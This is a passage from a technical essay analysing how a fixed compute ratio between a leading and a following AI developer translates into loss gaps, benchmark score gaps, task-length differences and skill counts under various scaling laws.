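| 10^28 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The leader runs out of text first. While the follower's compute grows from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, only the leader is short of text, and the ratio rises from 0.66 to 0.72. If the stock of text were ten times as large, the shortage and the change in the ratio would not begin until compute was over a hundred times greater.

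The ratio would stay constant at r^(−α) = 0.45 if we measured loss from the higher floor E + F, but F counts as reducible here because more text would remove it.

Developers can also go through the same text more than once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the standard law for this, in which the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially. With U unique tokens and k extra passes, the effective amount of data is

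D_eff = U × [1 + h × (1 − e^(−k/h))]

where the fitted constant h sets how quickly repeats lose their value. However large k gets, D_eff stays below U × (1 + h). Repetition therefore lowers the extra floor but doesn't remove it, and the ratio still tends to 1. A training method that got more out of each pass would lower the floor further. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses this law to compare ordinary next-token models with diffusion models and, as the title says, finds in favour of the latter. If only one developer made such a switch, the floors would differ and a gap would remain.

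Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that too much repetition makes a model worse. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared them with models trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. But of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than the single pass, which the standard law doesn't allow. In a separate test with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion.

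In their fit, loss therefore reaches its minimum at a finite compute budget. With half a billion unique tokens, the best model has 164 million parameters and trains for 5.3 passes over them, using about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Any further compute raises the loss. Two developers with the same text and more compute than that would both do best to train that model, so the gap between them would be zero and the ratio 1. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the useful budget. If that held up to ten trillion tokens, the limit would be near 10^27 FLOP, though this extrapolates the data by a factor of 20,000. Chai and Xiong also used only one training recipe, and they cite work in which regularisation and combining several models changed the loss attainable from a fixed text.

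Synthetic text, which a model writes, could widen the gap between the two developers again, because producing it takes compute and the leader has more. If it were as good as new human text and took little compute to make, D could keep growing and the ratio would move back towards r^(−γ). Patel and Han note that the labs use synthetic text widely, but they didn't test whether it can extend a collection of text without hurting performance, which they regard as a crucial open question. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought found no convincing case that a shortage of data would stop AI progress from accelerating, though it expects shortages to slow progress.

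### Compute outside pretraining

Developers use their chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and answering users as well as for pretraining. If the leader uses a share p_L of its compute for the pretraining run and the follower uses a share p_F, the ratio in the formula is r × p_L/p_F. For example, if the leader has ten times as many chips but uses 20% of them for pretraining while the follower uses 60%, the ratio is 3.3. When r is fixed, the ratio in the formula stays fixed only if p_L/p_F does too.

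Developers who expect heavy use also get less from a given pretraining budget, because they train a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, on more text than is compute-optimal. Patel and Han put this overtraining at up to 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for frontier models. If that means 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the model at a given budget has a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the optimal tokens. In the refitted formula, the parameter term then grows by a factor of 2.2 and the data term falls to 0.43 of its optimal value. The reducible loss rises by 35%, as much as if compute had been cut by a factor of 5.4. If both developers overtrain this much, the ratio of their reducible losses stays at 0.66 and the gap widens by 35%. If only the leader does, its tenfold compute lead lowers loss by less than a twofold lead would if neither overtrained.

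Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts at a task and rewards the ones that succeed. It can raise capability without lowering the loss on text, so the formula leaves it out. RL's share of compute was small at first but has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute and reports that RL compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3.

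Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on how the returns to RL scale. For a given model and set of training problems, they found that the pass rate on similar unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = P_0 + (P_max − P_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^q)

P_0 is the starting pass rate, P_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and q is the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the paper's largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

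A developer's shortfall from the ceiling is (P_max − P_0) / (1 + (C/C_mid)^q). When C is far above C_mid, this is close to a power law, and a fixed compute ratio has the same effect as it has on loss. The leader's shortfall is r^(−q) times the follower's, and the difference in pass rate goes to zero. Earlier on the curve, the difference grows until it peaks when the two developers are equally far from C_mid on a logarithmic scale, one above it and one below. At that peak, with r = 10 and q = 1, the leader has made 76% of the possible gain and the follower 24%.

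All of this assumes that rivals have the same ceiling, which they may not. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. If one developer made that precision change and another didn't, the difference in their pass rates would approach 0.09 as their compute grew, whatever their compute ratio.

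The ceiling is hard to confirm from part of a curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, with RL and fitted its scores with both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both matched the observed range well. With the straight line, a fixed compute ratio would give a constant difference in score until scores neared 100%, as with a logarithmic loss curve. The data are therefore consistent both with a gap that closes, as the S-shaped curve implies, and with one that persists over the range that matters to two rivals.

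The loss formula also leaves out the compute used for inference, which is the running of a finished model. A model can often give a better answer if it reasons for longer. *Meek Models*, by Gundlach and colleagues, adopts the hypothesis that inference compute substitutes for training compute, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. Effective compute is then the product of the two. A leader with ten times the follower's training compute and ten times its inference compute would have 100 times the effective compute, and the reducible-loss ratio would be 0.44 instead of 0.66. The paper uses the hypothesis to argue that inference has the same diminishing returns as training, though it allows that a lot of inference compute might do something qualitatively different.

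Under this hypothesis, the relevant quantity is inference compute per answer, which depends on the number of users as well as the number of chips. A leader with ten times the follower's inference chips but also ten times the users has no more compute per answer than the follower, so its effective ratio stays at 10.

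## What can a shrinking absolute loss gap say about capability?

*Meek Models* argues that capabilities converge because the loss gap shrinks. The scaling formula covers only the loss gap, so the conclusion also depends on an assumption about how loss relates to capability. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities are monotonic functions of loss, meaning that a lower loss never reduces them.

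A monotonic function isn't enough, though. Take 1/R, one divided by the reducible loss. It rises as the loss falls, but with a tenfold compute ratio the leader's value is always 1.5 times the follower's, so the difference between them grows without limit. The argument needs a capability f(L) that tends to a finite value as the loss approaches the floor. If f also has a finite slope there, then close to the floor

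f(L_leader) − f(L_follower) ≈ s × (L_follower − L_leader)

where s is the steepness of f at the floor. The capability gap is then just the loss gap in other units, and it shrinks at the same rate. So the case for the absolute gap depends on whether the capabilities people care about behave like f.

### Extra information per token

The absolute loss gap matters partly because it has a concrete meaning in data compression. An encoder that uses a model's probabilities can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, and a decoder with the same model can recover it. The average number of bits per token is therefore the model's loss, converted from nats to bits. The absolute loss gap, converted the same way, is the average number of extra bits per token needed to store text with the follower's model instead of the leader's.

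With the refitted Chinchilla coefficients, a follower at 10^24 FLOP could compress a million tokens to 353 kilobytes, and a leader with ten times the compute could compress them to 345, a difference of 8.7 kilobytes before rounding. When the follower reaches 10^27 FLOP and the leader still has ten times the compute, the difference is 2.5 kilobytes.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent, and argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. On that view, knowledge of physics, grammar or programming reduces the number of bits needed to encode the text. Unlike a benchmark score, this measure also doesn't depend on which questions someone chose to ask.

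But compression counts every bit equally, whether it was saved by predicting that a writer will prefer "large" to "big" or by predicting how a proof continues. The 2.5 kilobytes might come entirely from predicting word choices like the first, and we can't tell from the size of the file.

### How much text does it take to tell two models apart?

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gave loss a more practical interpretation. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and must decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows both probability distributions and adds up the evidence from each token. The number of tokens the judge needs is inversely proportional to the model's reducible loss, so halving that loss would double the judge's time (*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*).

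Gundlach and colleagues changed the question. In their version a human wrote the text, and the judge must decide which of two models predicts it better. For each token, the judge adds

ln(leader's probability / follower's probability)

to a running total. On average each token adds the absolute loss gap. For a 5% error rate, the judge stops when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and picks the leader, or when it reaches −2.94 and picks the follower. If the judge is right 95% of the time, the average final total is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65 nats. By a result called Wald's identity, the average total equals the average number of tokens times the average contribution per token, so

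expected tokens = 2.65 / (L_follower − L_leader)

The table applies this to the refitted Chinchilla curve with a tenfold compute ratio. The last two columns give the answers to the original question, with the same 5% error rate.

| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Absolute loss gap | Tokens to tell which model predicts better | Tokens to tell the follower's model from a human | Tokens to tell the leader's model from a human |
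|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.048 | 55 | 19 | 28 |
| 10^25 | 0.032 | 83 | 28 | 42 |
| 10^26 | 0.021 | 126 | 42 | 64 |
| 10^27 | 0.014 | 189 | 64 | 96 |

The two models become harder to tell apart, but slowly. A thousandfold increase in both developers' compute raises the number of tokens the judge needs from 55 to 189, which is still only a long paragraph. For the judge to need 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the follower would have to train with around 2 × 10^42 FLOP.

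These counts are probably too low, because the thresholds guarantee a 5% error rate only if one of the two models wrote the text. When a human wrote it, the error rate also depends on how much the evidence varies from token to token. If the follower's model makes all the leader's errors plus some of its own, the formula roughly holds. If the two models' errors are small and unrelated, the judge needs (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as much text, where ρ is the reducible-loss ratio. At ρ = 0.66 that is about five times as much, or 270 tokens in the first row and 940 in the last, which is still only a page or two. Gundlach and colleagues leave open when the test's conditions hold, one of which is that language has stable statistics and no unlimited long-range dependence.

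People also need much more text than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need more by a constant factor. Their rough guess for this factor has a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 290. At a factor of 50, the 55 tokens become about 2,800 and the 189 become about 9,500, but the trend stays the same because the factor is constant. To measure the factor, they propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop once they are 90% sure of its source.

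How the counts relate to capability is less clear. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that indistinguishability implies competence. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's chess from another grandmaster's, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level, since most games are shorter. They stress that competence doesn't imply indistinguishability, because a program can play superb Go in a style nobody would mistake for a human's. For two models, the assumption would imply equal competence only once no judge could tell them apart on any text of practical length. The fitted curve stays far from that point at any realistic amount of compute.

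The last two columns of the table are also hard to reconcile with the convergence argument. In the original test, the leader's model always lasts 1.5 times as long as the follower's before the judge detects it, and its lead grows from 9 tokens to 32. With the same statistics, the gap closes if the judge compares the models with each other but persists if the judge compares each with a human. The adapted test restates the loss gap in tokens, so it gives no separate reason to think the loss gap is the right thing to measure.

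### Benchmark scores as functions of loss

Better evidence would be a measured link between loss and success at tasks. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. Their curve is a sigmoid, which can be written as

score = S_0 + (S_max − S_0) / (1 + e^(k(L − L_mid)))

S_0 is the score of a very weak model, S_max is the ceiling, L_mid is the loss at which a model scores halfway between the two, and k is the steepness. The fitted ceiling was 80%, and no model in the data scored above that.

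The losses in this fit come from a Chinchilla formula rather than from measurements. The formula uses only a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, so it assigns the same loss to any two models of the same size and amount of data, whatever the quality of that data. The fit therefore shows that scores rise in an S-shape with scale, but it can't show that loss predicts the scores any better than scale does.

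Still, if the sigmoid is right, its consequences for a fixed compute ratio are easy to calculate. The next table combines the 80% ceiling with three invented values: a guessing score of 25%, a midpoint 0.15 nats above the floor, and a k of 20 per nat. The last column is for tasks that require five correct answers in a row, which Gundlach and colleagues model by raising the score to the fifth power.

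| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Absolute loss gap | Follower's score (%) | Leader's score (%) | Score gap (points) | Gap on five-answer tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.109 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 10 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 0.072 | 36.8 | 54.6 | 18 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 0.048 | 54.6 | 66.4 | 12 | 8 |
| 10^25 | 0.032 | 66.4 | 71.8 | 5 | 6 |
| 10^26 | 0.021 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10^27 | 0.014 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 1 | 2 |

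The score gap first widens from 10 points to 18 while the loss gap shrinks, because the sigmoid gets steeper towards its midpoint and for a while this outweighs the smaller difference in loss. So even if scores depend only on loss, the capability gap can grow as the loss gap shrinks on tasks that models are just learning to do. On the five-answer tasks, the gap peaks later and lower. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when the compute ratio keeps growing, and attribute the lower peak to the 80% ceiling, since 0.8 to the fifth power is only 0.33.

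A harder test would have its midpoint closer to the floor. If the midpoint in the example moves from 0.15 to 0.05 nats above the floor and k stays at 20, the largest score gap falls from 18 points to about 9. So if k stays the same, the shrinking absolute loss gap implies that a fixed compute ratio should produce smaller and smaller score gaps, even on new tests. But if harder tests are also steeper per nat, the largest gap may not fall at all. Fogelson and colleagues have since described benchmark scores as sigmoids in the logarithm of the loss, which get steeper per nat as the reducible loss shrinks.

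Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did measure the losses. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, and averaged the models' error rates over 17 tasks. The average fell exponentially as the loss fell. For models trained on the RedPajama collection, with loss measured on C4 web text, the fit was

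error = 0.857 − 2.21 × e^(−0.715 L)

They fitted this curve to six smaller models and combined it with a scaling law for loss to predict the error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. That model used 20 times as much compute as all six together. The prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value for RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.94% for the third collection, RefinedWeb. This is the best evidence that capability, averaged over many tasks, is a smooth function of loss.

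The exponential has a finite slope at the floor, so it meets the condition for convergence. In the RedPajama fit, the loss floor is 1.84 nats and the compute exponent is 0.136. Near the floor, reducing loss by 0.01 nats lowers error by about 0.4 percentage points. A tenfold compute lead would then lower error by 2.9 points when the follower trains with 10^24 FLOP and by 1.3 points at 10^27, if both developers use 20 tokens per parameter. These figures extrapolate from runs of less than 10^22 FLOP.

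The fit has two weaknesses. First, it is accurate only for the average. Its predictions for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, missed by 26% to 82% depending on the training data, and leaving out one of the six models raised the prediction error on the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.64%. Second, the formula implies a minimum error rate, which is 26% for RedPajama (using L = 1.84), 19% for C4 and 21% for RefinedWeb. Taken literally, this means that no amount of compute would let a model trained on RedPajama answer more than 74% of the questions correctly. I see no obvious reason why the unpredictability of web text should limit how many questions a model can answer, so I would read that ceiling as a product of the formula.

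### Does the ceiling do all the work?

If two developers' models both keep improving on a test with a maximum score of 100%, their scores must eventually converge as both approach that maximum, even if a gap in capability remains. Convergence may therefore reflect the test's narrowness, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They introduced the distinguishing-tokens test partly for this reason.

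Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, show that the convergence doesn't even require loss. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted scores on twelve benchmarks directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^a

Q is the score, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives zero, and A and a are constants for each benchmark. When fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the formula predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2 percentage points. It also extrapolated better than the two-stage method, which predicts loss first and then the score, compounding the errors of the two stages.

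This formula has no entropy floor, and Q rises towards 100%. (A variant has a lower ceiling, to allow for ambiguous or mislabelled questions.) With a fixed compute ratio, the difference between the two scores still goes to zero, because both approach the same maximum. Because this happens in a formula without loss, a closing score gap can't show that the absolute loss gap is the right measure.

But some real jobs have ceilings too. If a hospital needs a model to sort incoming letters by department, a better model can't improve on one that sorts them all correctly. For work like that, models whose scores converge also converge in usefulness. The objection is decisive only where harder versions of the work remain after a model succeeds at the test.

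### Easy tokens in the average

Most tokens in ordinary text are common words and predictable endings, and the average loss weights them by how often they occur. A gap of 0.014 nats could mean that the leader is very slightly better on every token. It could also mean that the models are equal on 99% of tokens and differ by 1.4 nats on the other 1%, which could include tokens that depend on rare skills. With a difference of 1.4 nats, the leader gives the right token about four times the probability that the follower does.

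*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models with identical pretraining loss can perform quite differently on tasks. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on C4 had the lowest loss on C4 text but no matching advantage on the 17 tasks, and they warn against using a single loss to compare models trained on different data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises sigmoid fits for assuming that the average loss is enough to predict every score. It instead uses a small neural network to predict scores from the model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens.

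In defense of the absolute gap, the same formula may apply to each kind of token. If the reducible loss on mathematical text follows its own power law, then the gap on mathematical text also goes to zero at a fixed compute ratio. This argument is reasonable for the long run, but it gives little indication of how quickly the gap shrinks, because a rare or difficult kind of text may have a lower exponent. With half the refitted γ, the gap would shrink by 19% per tenfold increase in compute instead of 34%, and it might start from a much higher level.

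### Text prediction is not the goal

Users want working code and correct answers, so developers train their base models further to provide them. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without better text prediction, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI infers from many benchmarks. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, ECI rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models. If it does, two developers with equal base-model losses could still be far apart in capability, and a leader could use its extra compute for this further training.

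Pachocki's view is a partial answer, since later training has to draw on what the base model learned. Ivanov's estimate is consistent with that view, as roughly half of the progress disappears when perplexity stays fixed. But the estimate only supports the claim that loss is one ingredient of capability, and the convergence argument requires a stronger claim.

Gundlach and colleagues raise a similar doubt. Predicting a fixed distribution of human text requires a limited set of abilities, but reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what models learn from and can take them beyond imitating people. Without a fixed distribution, the two developers no longer approach the same minimum loss, and the researchers say they are uncertain whether their model applies.

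Gundlach and colleagues' other reservation is that small differences between models could matter in competition, just as a tiny difference in speed can decide who wins every race. An opponent can also look for situations that the other side's model handles badly. The absolute loss gap averages over text that neither side chose, so it can be close to zero while an attacker still finds many weak points. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on board games in which players with exponentially growing compute might keep extending their lead. They add that diminishing returns may return as players approach perfect play, which would help the follower only in contests where perfect play is within reach.

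## Why might the ratio of reducible losses matter more?

A shrinking loss gap can stay important if the work becomes more sensitive to errors as models improve. Suppose one bookkeeper gets one entry in a thousand wrong and another gets two wrong. Their chances of completing a page of 20 entries without a mistake are similar, at 98% and 96%, but for a ledger of 1,000 entries the chances are 37% and 14%. On long ledgers, the twofold ratio between their error rates matters more than the 0.1-percentage-point difference in their accuracy.

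The reducible-loss ratio is the quantity in the scaling formulas closest to this comparison, and it stays at 0.66 for a tenfold compute lead. The ratio may also matter for reasons unrelated to length. The last fraction of a nat of loss could depend on many rare skills, and what a model learns in reducing it could carry over to other tasks.

### Success over many tokens

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), set out to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. If a model's loss per token is L, its typical probability of producing the right token is e^(−L). Where there is only one right answer, as in addition, the entropy is zero and all of the loss is reducible. If every one of T tokens has to be right, then

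success rate = e^(−RT)

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the number of digits in the answer rose from one to five, as the formula predicts. The ability to give correct long answers seemed to appear abruptly in larger models. But when the researchers counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with model size.

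Fogelson and colleagues connect this formula to compute. When RT is small, the error rate 1 − e^(−RT) is approximately RT, so halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss, which takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute. That is about 90 times with the original Chinchilla exponent, 49 times with the refitted exponent, and a million times with the 2020 exponent of 0.050. Under the refit, a tenfold compute lead removes about a third of the errors at any scale.

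The same formula gives the length of task that a model completes half the time. Setting the success rate to 1/2 gives

T = ln 2 / R = (ln 2 / K) × C^γ

A leader with r times the compute can handle tasks r^γ times as long. With r = 10 and the refitted coefficients:

| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Absolute loss gap | Follower's task length (tokens) | Leader's task length (tokens) | Difference (tokens) | Ratio |
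|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.048 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10^25 | 0.032 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 10^26 | 0.021 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 10^27 | 0.014 | 16.7 | 25.1 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The loss gap falls by more than two-thirds from the first row to the last, while the difference in task length more than triples. The lengths are unrealistically short because they come from the loss on web text, which includes misjudged word choices as well as real mistakes. The ratio is more credible than the lengths because K cancels out of it. It holds for any kind of token whose reducible loss falls with the same exponent. The exponents of 0.07 and 0.10 from Meta's coupled formula would give ratios of 1.17 and 1.26.

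In the S-shaped curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, harder tests produce smaller score gaps as long as the curve's steepness per nat stays the same, but in e^(−RT) the steepness rises with the length of the task. For any two models, there is a task length at which their success rates differ most. With a ratio of 0.66, the follower succeeds 30% of the time at that length and the leader 45%, at any scale. As both developers' compute grows, the gap on any given task eventually closes, but the same 15-point gap appears on a longer task.

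### Running sums

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) makes the same argument about steps instead of tokens. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task of ln s / ln p steps with probability s. At a success rate of 50%, raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the task about ten times as long, from 69 steps to 693.

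They then designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Sinha and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the 15th turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains from size didn't seem to diminish, though the team didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

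In another test, models that could reason before answering received many words at once. The team searched for the largest number of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If each model's error rate is constant, GPT-5 makes one mistake in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet makes one in 1,900. Their step accuracies are 99.99% and 99.95%, so they would look nearly identical on a test of single steps, but GPT-5 can do a task about five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet can.

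These results show that tiny differences in accuracy can matter a great deal, but not that pretraining loss causes those differences. Under the formula with the refitted exponent, a fivefold difference in length would require almost 9,000 times the compute, an implausible ratio between two leading developers. Reasoning had a far larger effect than a tenfold compute lead would have. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks it, managed at most six steps in one reply, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. A developer that is better at training models to reason could easily overcome a rival's 1.5-fold advantage from pretraining.

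Sinha and colleagues also say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where a model has many possible actions and several plans may be correct. Measured time horizons are a better guide to that kind of work because they are based on more realistic tasks.

### Errors that spread and errors that get fixed

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent. This matters less than it seems for a task with one right answer, because the probability that a model samples that answer is exactly the product of its probabilities for each token, given the correct tokens before it. The formula is approximate because it uses the same average loss for every answer. Suppose half the answers have a loss of 0.01 nats per token and half have 0.19. The average is 0.10, and for 20 tokens the formula predicts a success rate of 14%.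 The true rate is 42%, because the model gets 82% of the low-loss answers right. But if more compute lowers both losses by the same factor, success still depends only on R times T, and the leader can still do tasks 1.5 times as long at the same success rate.

A bigger problem is that the error rate can change during a task. In the running-sum test, accuracy per turn fell as the number of turns grew. To investigate, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. With an error-free history, models of over 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more new mistakes when the history contained more, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem.

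This effect makes no difference on a task that fails at the first mistake, because it raises the error rate only after a mistake. It matters when a model has a chance to recover, since the model is then most likely to make another mistake. *LongProc* (2025) also found signs of rising error rates in long written outputs. It used accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to calculate how accuracy would fall at greater lengths if the error rate per entry stayed constant. Most models did worse than predicted, although Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed close to the prediction on two tasks.

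Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue the opposite, that success falls more slowly than e^(−RT). In the studies they review, only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive, meaning they depend on distant context or can change the outcome. Syntax and the surrounding text largely determine the rest. If the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the length of the output, so does the risk of failure. They haven't measured how fast the number of decisive tokens grows, and they describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results.

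Both possibilities affect how far ahead the leader is. Suppose the expected number of serious errors is proportional to R times some function of the length T, and the leader again has ten times the compute:

| Expected errors grow with | Leader's task length compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| T² (errors become more frequent) | 1.2 times |
| T (constant error rate) | 1.5 times |
| √T | 2.3 times |
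| ln T | a growing multiple: 1,000 tokens against 100, then 1,000,000 against 10,000 |
| nothing, beyond a certain length | length no longer limits either model |

Arbuzov and colleagues consider the last three cases. In all but the bottom row, the difference in length keeps growing as both developers scale up. In the bottom row, a model that gets a limited number of decisions right can continue indefinitely, and both models' success rates approach 100%. The slower errors accumulate, the larger the leader's advantage, but the advantage disappears once errors stop accumulating.

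Checking and correcting can have the same effect. If tests catch nine out of ten errors for both developers, both can handle tasks ten times as long, and the ratio stays at 1.5. If tests catch every error, the ratio has no practical importance. Majumdar argues that this depends on the task. In code, an error mostly affects nearby tokens, and a checker can find it from what the model has written so far. In a poem, a bad choice in the first line can affect every line after it, and no checker can judge the whole poem before it is finished. Software, where long tasks matter most commercially, is therefore also one of the fields where a follower can most easily compensate for a higher error rate with more testing.

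*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) instead attributes mistakes on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic to small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that retrieves information from earlier tokens. These inaccuracies accumulate and cause a mistake when they cross a threshold. The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. The formula doesn't include loss, so a fixed compute ratio would give a fixed ratio of task lengths only if it had a regular effect on the noise rate, which nobody has shown.

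### Loss is not a count of mistakes

A model can reduce its loss without making fewer mistakes. If it raises its probability for a correct token from 0.6 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls from 0.51 nats to 0.11. But a model that always picks its most likely token would pick the correct one at either probability.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* separates these effects. For each token, it counts how many wrong tokens the model ranked above the right one, then splits the loss into three terms. Error-entropy measures how widely those ranks are spread, self-alignment measures how well the model's probabilities match its own pattern of errors, and confidence reflects the overall size of the probabilities it gives to correct tokens. In tests of 32 models, only error-entropy followed a power law in model size, and its share of the loss was smaller in larger models. If that finding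 holds, equal ratios of loss needn't mean equal ratios of mistakes, especially at the frontier. But the evidence for preferring error-entropy is modest. Across all models on Wikipedia text, a power law explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy, compared with 84% for the full loss.

Error-entropy also counts harmless surprises in word choice. A more useful measure would cover only the tokens on which success depends. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of long texts in which perplexity on the 9% of tokens that needed distant context correlated at −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the other 91% had almost no correlation with it. The e^(−RT) argument holds only if the reducible loss on those context-dependent tokens follows a power law, and the fits to average web text don't establish that.

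### Rare skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation of the power law that would change what small differences in loss mean. In this model, predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. A network either has a quantum or doesn't. It learns them in order of how often they are useful, and greater scale lets it learn more of them.

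Suppose that the share of predictions that need skill number k is proportional to k^(−(1+z)), where z is a positive constant, and that lacking a skill costs the same number of nats each time the model needs it. After a model has learned the first n skills, its reducible loss comes from all the others:

R ∝ Σ k^(−(1+z)) over all k > n, which is approximately n^(−z)/z

The reducible loss is thus a power of the number of skills learned. Solving for n and comparing two developers gives

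n_leader / n_follower = (R_leader / R_follower)^(−1/z) = r^(γ/z)

A fixed compute ratio therefore means a fixed ratio of skills. To put a number on it, Michaud and colleagues suggest that each skill may take up the same number of parameters. In compute-optimal training with the refitted Chinchilla exponents, ten times the compute means 3.3 times the parameters, so the leader would have 3.3 times as many skills. If a follower starts with 1,000 skills, an arbitrary figure, the numbers develop like this:

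| Follower's compute (relative) | Follower's skills | Leader's skills | Difference | Loss gap (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,300 | 2,300 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 10,600 | 7,300 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 10,600 | 34,500 | 23,900 | 0.44 |

In each row, the leader has over three times as many extra skills as in the row before, but each skill comes up in text about a fifth as often. Together, these changes shrink the loss gap by a third. On this account, the number of things that only the leader's model can do grows even as the gap in nats shrinks.

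The model also predicts that if a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a skill, the reducible loss should fall as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of z/(1+z). Using the refitted parameter exponent of 0.348 as z would imply a data exponent of 0.26, but the refit gives 0.37. Calculating z from the data exponent instead reduces the ratio of skills from 3.3 to 2.0. The difference in the number of skills still grows, but the size of the leader's advantage is uncertain.

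Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 puzzles. Each puzzle was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones had an odd or even sum. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. Small networks learned the common puzzles first and learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, but their average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

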